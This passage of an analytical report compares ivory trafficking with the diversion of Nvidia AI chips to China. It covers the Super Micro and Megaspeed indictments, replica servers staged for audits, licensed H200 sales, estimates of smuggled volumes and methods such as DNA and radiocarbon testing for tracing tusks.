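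Experts disagree about where the ivory came from. Some suspect that it leaked from government stockpiles. Others think poachers recently killed the elephants in the Kavango–Zambezi conservation area, which spans parts of Angola, Botswana, Namibia, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Stiles thinks most of the ivory found in Vietnam probably came from southern Africa, but that fits both explanations, since the region has large herds and large stockpiles.

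How many elephants were recently killed for this ivory depends on whether it was fresh or came from old stores. The four seizures in the table total about 6 tonnes, and Stiles cites an estimate that officials catch only about a tenth of the ivory in illegal trade, which would imply some 60 tonnes. At 10 kilograms an elephant, roughly what Stiles's estimate for the Tanzanian tusks suggests, 60 tonnes of fresh ivory would represent about 6,000 dead elephants. If all of it came from old stores, poachers need not have killed any elephants for it recently. These figures are only illustrative, because a few large seizures are a poor basis for estimating a whole trade.

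Leaked ivory could reduce poaching for a while. ’t Sas-Rolfes and colleagues point out that a stolen tusk adds to supply just as a sold one does, except that criminals keep the money. But a government can hardly present a leaking store as a reserve for controlled sales, and the leak strengthens the case for burning what is left. The rumour of swapped tusks in Mogadishu in the 1980s suggests that stores have long been vulnerable.

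Evidence from the earlier crisis favours fresh poaching, at least for that period. Hsiang and Sekar cite a study that carbon-dated ivory from 14 seizures and found that the elephants had typically died about 19 months earlier. Tusks from a government vault would usually be much older. Carbon-dating the 2026 ivory would help to show whether it came from fresh poaching or government stores. The DNA tests under way in Thailand can show where the elephants lived but not when they died. Checking government stores against their records would also help, but Tanzania has not yet published even the weight of the 504 tusks.

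## How permitted chip exports have been diverted to China

The ivory smugglers of 2026 hid tusks inside logs, but in the cases American prosecutors have brought over AI chips allegedly sent to China, the first shipment usually went openly to a buyer who seemed entitled to it. Until November 2026, most companies in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand could buy Nvidia's most advanced chips without an American licence.

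Court papers describe much the same route in most cases. A company in a permitted country orders the goods and tells the seller it will use them itself, though the real customer is in China. When the goods arrive, the company or its shipping agent sends them on to China. BIS may never see an application, because the first sale doesn't need a licence. In that case, only the seller's staff check the buyer's story beforehand.

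The diverted chips are usually inside servers. Nvidia mostly sells its data-centre chips to manufacturers, which build them into servers and sell the servers to companies that run data centres. Each sale puts another company between Nvidia and whoever ends up with the chip.

### The charges of March 2026

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a server maker in San Jose, California. Prosecutors did not name the company, but its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirmed the same day that the case concerned its people and said that it was not a defendant. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales in Taiwan. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

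The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, identified only as "Company-1", to order servers as if for the firm's own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its site in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

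Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. In March, prosecutors said that at least $510 million worth was diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Press reports often treat the full $2.5 billion as the value of the goods that reached China.

Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a close reading of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and of helping to produce false leases, which made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying. It made sense for the compliance staff to ask about leases, because a company that buys billions of dollars' worth of servers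 needs somewhere to run them.

Neither the defendants nor Super Micro ever had an export licence for these sales to China, so the defendants did not misuse one. The false papers went to Super Micro, the seller. Most buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand now need a licence, so BIS can examine a buyer's claims before the goods leave, but a false lease that satisfied Super Micro might also satisfy BIS.

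### Replica servers

Auditors who visited Company-1's warehouses expected to see the servers it had bought. Prosecutors allege that the defendants and their associates had sent the real servers to China and then filled the warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of Super Micro's machines. The Justice Department published photographs of some dummies that it says were in a rented warehouse during a Super Micro audit in August 2025.

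Some of the same replicas were allegedly used again that December for a post-shipment verification, a visit by US Commerce Department officers to check that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Sun and another broker are accused of putting labels and serial-number stickers on the replicas and packing them in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them at work. Prosecutors describe this as an attempt to pass the inspection, but their March announcement does not establish that the officers were fooled.

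The replicas were designed to pass a stock count. If a company has bought 1,000 servers and shipped 900 of them to China, an inspector should find 100. With 900 replicas added, the inspector finds 1,000, each with a box and a number that match the inspector's list.

Ivory inspectors had the same difficulty. In Mogadishu, counting the tusks could not reveal whether someone had replaced large ones with small ones, though the low average weight gave a clue. A good replica of a server gives no such clue from the outside, but switching it on would expose it.

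### Megaspeed and the December indictment

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaced an earlier one and added a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. It accuses him of buying servers for Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based in Singapore, and for customers in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Megaspeed had been one of Nvidia's largest customers in the region. The indictment appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked the company to chip smuggling, according to Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026).

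Shao allegedly paid for servers, coordinated their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide that the orders came from Megaspeed or its customers. The Justice Department says one of these companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Prosecutors also say the customers included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reproduces some of the text messages quoted in the indictment. Around late February 2025, Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not become a customer because it could not pass Super Micro's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, and wrote that the real buyer was Megaspeed. A Japanese name on the order would probably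 have raised few questions, since Japanese buyers generally need no licence. If each server held the usual eight chips, the order came to more than 8,000 chips.

In July 2025, after Nvidia had decided to stop supplying Megaspeed, Liaw allegedly urged Shao to order another 256 servers quickly. These messages are strong evidence of what Liaw knew if they are authentic and complete. But prosecutors chose which ones to quote, and no court has yet heard his response.

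| Person | Alleged part in the scheme | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liaw, 71, US citizen | Steered sales at Super Micro and helped to lift holds | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Chang, 53, Taiwanese citizen | Dealt with Company-1 and managed access for auditors | At large |
| Sun, 44, Taiwanese citizen | Brokered orders and staged replica servers | Pleaded guilty in October 2026 |
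| Shao, 52, Chinese citizen | Financed purchases and coordinated shipments | At large, reportedly in China |

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). His trial was due to start in November, but Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that it will now start in March 2027, because Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defence.

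Sun admitted conspiring to break export controls, conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, lists a fourth offence, obstruction of justice. His plea makes it much harder to dispute that a scheme existed, but it doesn't prove what Liaw, Chang or Shao did.

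Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, says the accused deceived the company too. Super Micro has cut ties with all three people charged in March, and its independent directors are investigating. Megaspeed, which is not a defendant either, says it runs a lawful business and is conducting an internal inquiry.

### What Nvidia checked

Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of taking part in the alleged diversion. Nvidia says it is cooperating with law enforcement (Combs, 2026, *Suspects conspired to divert Nvidia products to China, US Justice Department claims*), and Attorney General Todd Blanche has said his department has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

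Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Megaspeed had been unwilling to let Nvidia's staff look inside some boxes during a site visit, and that Nvidia's general counsel therefore put the company on a no-sell list (Forlini, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*, 2026). Huang dated this to July 2025, while Nvidia's spokesman has said June. Huang also said he believed people were smuggling servers containing Nvidia's chips, but argued that the company could do little about it because the chips probably leaked from its "customer's customer's customer".

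Nvidia tried to count Megaspeed's chips, but the count went badly. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. In December, it said it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it had found. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia told Washington it had visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

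Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had told US officials that Megaspeed bought 50,000 fewer chips through server makers than it really had. If, for example, Megaspeed had bought 150,000 chips and Nvidia's list showed 100,000, an inspector who found 100,000 would report none missing, even if the other 50,000 were in China. The undercount doesn't show that any chips went to China, but a clean inspection would not have ruled it out.

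The no-sell list had limits as well. Bloomberg found Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, months after the ban. Nvidia says the ban has stayed in force and that it has since sent only parts and replacement components, with the Commerce Department's permission. Both could be true if Megaspeed bought the servers from somebody else, because a manufacturer's private decision not to sell doesn't make a chip illegal to import into Malaysia.

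Another reason to want outside checks is that Jensen Huang has admitted to an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a former Megaspeed executive. It lasted from late 2024 to early 2026, continuing after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Some US officials suspect that she has links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the espionage claims, Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was an agent, and the indictment doesn't accuse her of wrongdoing.

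The government was also slow to act. It had been looking into Megaspeed since May 2024, but the Commerce Department only added the company to its Entity List of foreign firms that need a licence to receive American goods in late November 2026. Four other departments had reportedly wanted the listing for months. The listing also covers six firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand that officials consider affiliates. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc 2026), the Commerce Department usually refuses licences for listed firms, which also struggle to get spare parts.

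### Other prosecutions

The Super Micro case is by far the largest, but US prosecutors brought several others in 2025 and 2026.

In August 2025, US prosecutors charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran a small company in California, with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China without licences, partly through Singapore and Malaysia. That November, they charged four people in Florida in a case involving about 400 A100 chips, for which the group allegedly received nearly $3.9 million from China. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company had pleaded guilty to illegally exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors in a linked case alleged that workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand.

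In March 2026, Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English were charged with conspiracy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. They allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company to ship through Thailand, though the charge doesn't require that any chip arrived. On 1 October 2026, police arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through other countries. The FBI says he sold them to the Chinese government.

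Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers that Dell and Super Micro had supplied, in a case worth about $390 million. Police said the men had misled the suppliers about who would end up with the servers, which went on to Malaysia. The charge was fraud, because American export controls are not part of Singapore's law. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship advanced American AI chips.

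### Diversion or laundering

Nearly all of this is diversion. The Super Micro case closely matches the invented example of a server sold into a permitted country and then shipped to a forbidden one, including the buyer's alleged lie about its plans.

The replicas only hid the fact that lawful goods had left, which is not laundering, even though they used the labels and boxes of the legal trade. Owning an empty server case was not illegal. The alleged offences were the shipments and the attempt to deceive inspectors about them.

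The changed labels in the Houston case are nearer to laundering, though without them the shipment would have been plain smuggling. An officer who opened a box would have seen what looked like another company's chip and might have let it through as legal.

In none of these cases did a dealer in China use the paperwork from a licensed sale to cover other chips. No such paperwork existed for the H200 as late as February 2026, when the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

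### How many chips have reached China

There is no official count of the AI chips smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. CNAS extrapolated from public reports of smuggling, so its estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling goes unreported. Epoch AI, a research group, later estimated that the total smuggled by the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 660,000 H100s, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Neither estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

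The two figures are hard to compare because one counts chips in a single year and the other measures cumulative computing power. A newer chip counts as several H100s in Epoch's unit. Both ranges are too wide to show whether smuggling is a minor source of China's compute or one of its main sources.

The GB300s in the Malaysian trade records cost about $45,000 each ($787 million for 17,544). As a rough check, the table below applies that price to dollar values from court cases and press reports, including the $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips that the *Financial Times* reported had reached China in three months of 2025.

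| Goods | Value | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Everything Company-1 bought, 2024–2025 | $2.5 billion | 56,000 |
| Servers allegedly diverted, late April to mid-May 2025 | $510 million | 11,000 |
| *Financial Times* report, three months of 2025 | $1 billion | 22,000 |
| Lui case | $300 million | 7,000 |
| Hsu case | $160 million | 3,600 |

The true numbers are probably higher, since most of these chips were older and cheaper than the GB300. Even by this count, the servers allegedly diverted in those few weeks of 2025 held more than 10,000 chips, the bottom of CNAS's range for all of 2024. Smuggling may have grown between the two years, but 10,000 now looks too low for a year's total.

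The top of the range is harder to test. The Company-1, Lui and Hsu figures add up to about 66,000 chips over more than two years, and some of those chips may not have reached China. If CNAS's median of 140,000 for 2024 alone is about right, most smuggled chips have never appeared in a court case. That is plausible for a hidden trade, but it means the estimate is based mainly on chips nobody has traced.

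### BIS's officers abroad

BIS has about a dozen export control officers stationed outside the United States. CNAS noted in 2025 that one of them covered Australia and all of Southeast Asia. Other American officials can also carry out checks, but they have other duties. Congress gave BIS about $191 million for each of 2024 and 2025, and about $235 million for 2026. This budget covers licensing, rule-making and enforcement for every kind of controlled product. The servers allegedly diverted in those weeks of 2025 were worth more than twice BIS's budget for that year.

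Testing every server would be impractical for one officer. Company-1's purchases would have come to about 7,000 machines with eight chips each, which would take about 29 working weeks to test at ten minutes a machine.

But an officer who can choose which machines to test needs to test only a few. If a fraction f of the servers in a large warehouse are replicas and he tests n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one replica is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When half are replicas, five tests will expose the fraud 97% of the time. When a tenth are, five tests will expose it 41% of the time, and twenty tests will expose it 88% of the time.

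The formula assumes that the officer chooses which machines to inspect and can open every box, which Megaspeed reportedly did not allow Nvidia's staff to do. It also assumes that he visits, and BIS makes too few visits. The December 2025 check on Company-1 came about seven months after the servers at the centre of the case had allegedly left for China, so it could help to convict somebody but was too late to keep the chips out.

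## Whether licensed chip sales to China would hide smuggling or replace it

In January 2026 BIS opened a legal route into China for Nvidia's H200, a chip that smugglers were already selling there. The closest parallel in the ivory trade is CITES's approval of China as a buyer in 2008. Both decisions let a supervised quantity of restricted goods into a market that smugglers were supplying. The legal goods could either draw customers away from the smugglers or give the smugglers cover. One difference is that Beijing wanted the ivory but has held back most of the chips.

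### The terms of sale

BIS judges the buyer named in each application, and its rule has no list of approved buyers. The chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which allows Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The seller must confirm that no military user will get the chips or rent time on them. A Chinese cloud company that receives the chips may not share model weights trained on them with anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

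A volume cap limits the total computing power of a given chip sold to China to half of what customers in the United States have received since that chip went on sale. If American customers have received a million H200s, China may buy up to half a million, and the cap rises with American sales.

The easier review covers only chips exported from the United States. Factories in Taiwan make the H200, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still applies a presumption of denial to licence applications to ship it directly from Taiwan to China, or to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips to the United States first, where the laboratory tests that BIS requires should stop an exporter from passing off a Blackwell as an H200.

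The detour is also how the government collects its 25% share, which President Trump had announced on social media and which is not in the BIS rule. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), Washington raised tariffs on chips of the same performance at the same time. Nvidia pays the tariff when the chips enter the United States.

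### Approvals, stockpiles and deliveries

In March, 24/7 Wall St. (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China. By May, Washington had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, was unsure the company would earn anything from them (Zafar, *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China*). In mid-July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). A month later, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*).

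On 19 November Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legal powers to publish the licence records, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The records show far more approvals than deliveries.

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Approved by Washington, December 2025 to May 2026 (Nvidia and AMD) | 879,000 |
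| Stored in Hong Kong in early November, awaiting Beijing's permission (H200) | About 600,000 |
| Beijing's likely total approvals, as reported in July (H200) | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Received by each of several large Chinese internet companies (H200) | About 10,000 |

The first figure comes from AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), which lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The others come from AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If "several" companies means about five, roughly 50,000 licensed H200s had reached the mainland by November, about 6% of the number Washington approved.

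Beijing is the main obstacle. It worries about depending on American technology, and officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of American chips for training models but should prefer Chinese processors for running them. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that companies had to keep most of the chips the US allowed them to buy outside the mainland. China also rationed the ivory it bought in the 2008 sale, but it wanted that ivory and was trying to make it last.

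On 17 November Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned, said Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation products to China. She didn't say why, or whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's refusals would be enough to explain the halt, but CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to* (2026) also points to closer scrutiny of the company since the revelations about Huang's affair.

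She also said that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these products to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. That figure is hard to reconcile with the stock in Hong Kong. At an assumed $27,000 a chip, $2.4 billion pays for about 89,000 chips, while the reported stock of 600,000 would cost $16 billion. Since hardly any had arrived by mid-July, most of the stock must have reached Hong Kong during that quarter. Perhaps the buyers had not yet taken ownership of most of it, or Reuters' two unnamed sources overestimated. Either way, nobody outside these companies has a reliable starting count of the lawful H200s in Hong Kong.

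### Which chips a licensed H200 would replace

Nobody seems to have applied Hsiang and Sekar's model of ivory sales to chips, so what follows is an inference from reported prices and deliveries.

Whether licensed sales displace smuggling depends on what the buyer would otherwise have done. A company that was about to buy a smuggled H200 server has a strong reason to prefer a licensed one. By the end of October, a dealer in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. At the price assumed above, eight licensed chips would cost $216,000.

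Licensed H200s would do less to displace smuggled Blackwells. Servers with these newer chips were being offered for more than 20 million yuan. A buyer willing to pay over three times as much for a faster machine may buy the H200s and still want the Blackwells.

Supporters of the sales would most like the H200 to replace chips made by Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, which would not affect smuggling. Some licensed chips would add to China's supply without replacing any others, because Chinese companies want more computing power than they can get. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that they can legally buy, with a total list price of more than $35 billion.

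The table below shows how much displacement matters. It uses two values from the ivory calculations, in which 100 legal items displace about 29 illegal ones if the response to price is weak and about 67 if it is strong. Nobody has measured how chip smugglers respond to price. The last column assumes that no licensed chip replaces a Huawei chip.

| Licensed H200s entering the mainland | Smuggled chips displaced, weak response | Smuggled chips displaced, strong response | Net gain in chips for China |
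|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 14,000 | 33,000 | 17,000 to 36,000 |
| 200,000 | 57,000 | 133,000 | 67,000 to 143,000 |
| 600,000 | 171,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 to 429,000 |

China's ivory ration was tiny compared with the smuggled supply, but the stock of licensed chips is large by the same comparison. The H200 has about the same raw computing power as the H100, so the Hong Kong stock alone nearly equals Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Releasing it could eliminate much of the smuggling business, at least in H200s.

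Licensed chips would add to China's computing power, which the controls are meant to limit, just as smuggled ones do. This is the biggest difference from ivory. A government does no harm by selling a tusk from an elephant that died of old age, so any poaching the sale displaces is a gain. If each licensed chip displaced one smuggled chip, China would still get the same number of chips, and the United States would gain only some knowledge of who has them.

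Licensed sales could also reduce smuggling overall while increasing the number of smuggled chips that reach the Chinese military. Poaching kills an elephant no matter who buys the ivory, but the US government cares far more about a chip in a missile laboratory than one running a shopping app. The laboratory can't get a licence. If Alibaba and Tencent switch to licensed chips, the price of smuggled chips falls, and the laboratory can afford more of those still coming in. For example, if commercial firms were buying 80 smuggled servers a month and barred institutions 20, the figures after licensed sales began might be 40 and 30. Smuggling would fall by 30%, but military research would get 50% more smuggled servers.

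### What a lawful H200 can cover

Before the first licensed deliveries, an H200 in mainland China almost certainly meant that somebody had broken American law. Now its owner may have obtained it lawfully. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that in October Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on the US Entity List, published a notice naming a supplier for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. The notice did not confirm delivery or give the cards' origin. A year earlier an observer would have assumed that smugglers were involved, but now the cards may come from a licensed batch that somebody resold. That would also be illegal, but harder to trace to a particular smuggling route.

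A lawful H200 can't cover a smuggled Blackwell in the same way, because the two differ in name, appearance and performance. But a laboratory that has 10,000 licensed H200s and trains a strong model on smuggled Blackwells can claim it used the H200s. DeepSeek's critics and defenders had a similar dispute over which chips were used to train V3. An outsider can check the laboratory's claim by estimating how much computing the model needed and how long 10,000 H200s would take to supply it.

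Dealers have less reason to launder physical chips than they had to launder ivory. Legal ivory sold for more than smuggled ivory, so a dealer gained by making smuggled ivory look legal. Licensed H200s are cheaper than smuggled ones, which Chinese buyers pay extra for because they can't get enough licensed chips. A dealer therefore gains little by passing off a smuggled chip as licensed, but can profit by obtaining a licensed chip and selling it to a buyer BIS would refuse.

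The weak point is therefore the approved buyer. The *New York Times* looked for two such buyers and found no visible presence at either address, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). BIS had cleared New Matrix, a 17-month-old company, to assemble H200s into servers. Its listed office in Beijing was an empty shell, and corporate records link two of its main owners to Wise Road, a private equity firm on the Entity List. Analysts connected the other company, Maginfra, to the server maker Inspur, which is also on the list. The US government has not endorsed these findings. An empty office doesn't prove that chips were diverted, but it resembles the leased data-centre space that Company-1 allegedly invented.

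BIS says it reviews every application carefully for security risks and hired more than 90 enforcement officers this year. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. If so, BIS may have reviewed applications least carefully when the number of licences was growing fastest.

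Some of the concealment is now meant to deceive Chinese authorities. Reuters' sources said that small quantities of H200s had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. If those chips came from the licensed stock in Hong Kong, which American export law treats as part of China, their owners may have been evading Chinese import limits. Importers could then use a Chinese permit for 10,000 chips to hide a few thousand more, if customs officers count boxes without checking serial numbers.

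### Nvidia's software and the demand for more

Legal ivory may have created new buyers by making ivory respectable. Engineers choosing a processor care more about what they are used to than about respectability. Chinese companies have written much of their code for Nvidia's software, which makes the H200 especially useful to them, and each licensed chip keeps that code in use. When the next generation arrives and BIS refuses to license it, these engineers will want it, and smugglers will sell it to them.

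Supporters of the sales count this dependence as a benefit. In a January press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, Kessler said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". A company that stays with Nvidia gives Huawei less money and fewer programmers. But that loyalty also raises demand for the forbidden chips, so it works against export control while helping Nvidia.

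This effect may be small. Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market had dropped from 95% to zero (Fortune's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (2025)), yet the price of smuggled H200 servers tripled over the following year. Demand for Nvidia chips persisted without legal sales, and a few tens of thousands of licensed chips are unlikely to have added much to it.

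### How chips differ from tusks

Speculators could hoard tusks because ivory lasts, but chips lose value quickly. If the useful value of an H200 halved every two years, the stock in Hong Kong would lose about 30% of its value in a year. Nobody would hoard chips for a decade hoping they become rare. Over a shorter period, scarcity can raise prices faster than age lowers them, as the tripled server price shows, so a dealer who expects tighter rules next spring might still hold some back.

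Smugglers can't make H200s, whereas poachers can get new ivory wherever there are elephants. Every H200 that smugglers sell is one that Nvidia designed, a Taiwanese factory made, and a lawful customer bought first. The US government can therefore reduce the smuggled supply by limiting sales to the countries it passes through, and Nvidia could end the supply of new H200s by ceasing to make them. No government had that power over tusks. Nvidia's incentives also differ from those of the governments of Botswana and Namibia, which competed with poachers for buyers, because Nvidia has already been paid for a chip by the time someone smuggles it.

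Ivory buyers valued rarity and prestige, and some would have refused a substitute. Companies buy chips for computing power, and they can often use several weaker chips in place of a strong one, though this takes more electricity and engineering. This makes it easier for licensed chips to replace similar smuggled ones. It also means that the H200 becomes less attractive as Blackwell and its successors spread, so a licence for an older model can't satisfy demand for long.

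### The dispute over selling

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser when the policy began, argued in December 2025 that selling China chips a generation behind would take business from Huawei, though he conceded that Beijing had worked this out and was rejecting the chips. He also opposed Mast's bill to restrict the sales, and ArcaMax carried a report that he had endorsed a post saying the bill would handicap Trump in dealing with China. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He had an obvious commercial interest, but James Lewis, a technology specialist long at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, has also argued that cutting China off gives it more reason to build its own industry.

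Opponents think China will build that industry anyway and that American chips would help it in the meantime. Mast told a hearing in January that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*, 2026). His committee backed his bill by 42 votes to 2 (Roll Call, 2026). After a classified briefing in April, he and Rick Crawford, the intelligence committee's chairman, said that the controls had strengthened America's lead and that China was getting round them by smuggling and remote access (House Intelligence Committee, 2026).

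Two think tanks supplied much of the technical case. The Institute for Progress pointed out that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20, the best chip Nvidia could previously sell to China. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei would produce only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. If Huawei makes so little, Chinese buyers will take all of it whatever Nvidia sells, so licensed H200s would add to the supply of Huawei chips rather than replace it.

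Beijing's rationing strengthens that last argument. Officials steer the H200 towards training and reserve the running of models for Chinese processors, so they let in the chips that compete least with Huawei and refuse the rest. Supporters of the sales lose most of the benefit they hoped for, and Chinese laboratories get the training capacity that opponents fear. The opponents have the better case on the evidence so far, though there are still few of these chips on the mainland.

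### Which observations would decide

The clearest test of Sacks's argument is whether Huawei has trouble selling its chips after a large delivery of H200s. If Huawei still sells everything it makes, the H200s have added to China's computing power without weakening its industry. Unsold Huawei chips, or Chinese companies moving code back to Nvidia's software, would support his argument.

Investigators can't tell from the unofficial price whether licensed sales are replacing smuggling or hiding it, because in the ivory model both effects push the price down. The price rise over the past year isn't evidence against licensing either, since few licensed chips had arrived and demand for AI was surging. Investigators would have to buy or seize H200s from unofficial dealers and compare their serial numbers with the licence records. Serial numbers from licensed batches would mean that approved buyers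 were leaking chips. If the chips came from elsewhere and became scarcer after a large licensed delivery, the licensed sales would be replacing smuggled ones. If their supply stayed steady and approved firms held more H200s than their licences covered, that would point to licensed sales hiding smuggling.

This test is still possible despite Nvidia's halt, because the chips in Hong Kong can still cross the border if Beijing lets them. A sudden release would be easier to study than a gradual one. The 2008 ivory sale is hard to interpret partly because researchers had only yearly figures, so BIS would need monthly counts from before and after the release.

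## Telling a legal item from an illegal one: tusks and chips

Investigators can match a seized H200 to a licensed sale only if they can tell one chip from another. Wildlife officers have the same problem with tusks. They can read a mark on the tusk, test its DNA to find where the elephant lived, or measure its radiocarbon to find when the elephant died.

### Marks, DNA and radiocarbon

CITES asks governments to mark whole tusks, and cut pieces that are at least 20 centimetres long and weigh at least 1 kilogram, with punches, indelible ink or another permanent method. The mark has the same parts as in 1986. For example, KE 00/127/14 identifies the 127th tusk that Kenya marked in 2000, which weighs 14 kilograms.

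A mark is useful only if somebody keeps the list it refers to. Governments are supposed to report their ivory stocks to the CITES Secretariat by the end of February each year. According to *Elephant conservation, illegal killing and ivory trade* (2014), only ten had done so by that May. The Secretariat left the figures out of its report because thieves had recently robbed several government stores. In Ethiopia it tested a tablet app that stores a photograph of each tusk with its record, which would make it harder to swap large tusks for small ones, as somebody may have done in Mogadishu.

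DNA testing works on tusks that nobody has marked. Samuel Wasser, a biologist at the University of Washington, used mostly dung samples to map how elephants' DNA varies across Africa. His laboratory compares a small piece of ivory with that map and can usually tell where the elephant came from to within about 300 kilometres. According to The Journalist's Resource, a research digest for reporters, DNA tests traced nearly all of the 6.5 tons of ivory that officials in Singapore seized in 2002 to Zambia, which had asked CITES that same year to relax the rules on its elephants. Wasser's group also found the two tusks of one elephant in separate shipments, which suggests that the same traffickers sent both shipments.

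But a region of origin doesn't show whether a tusk is legal. The Kavango–Zambezi conservation area spans five countries, and an elephant poached there could have the same DNA as one that died of old age and whose tusks went into a government store. DNA also doesn't show where ivory was shipped from. Mary Rice of the Environmental Investigation Agency told Mongabay that the ivory Thailand found in logs from Zambia in October 2026 was unlikely to have come entirely from Zambian elephants.

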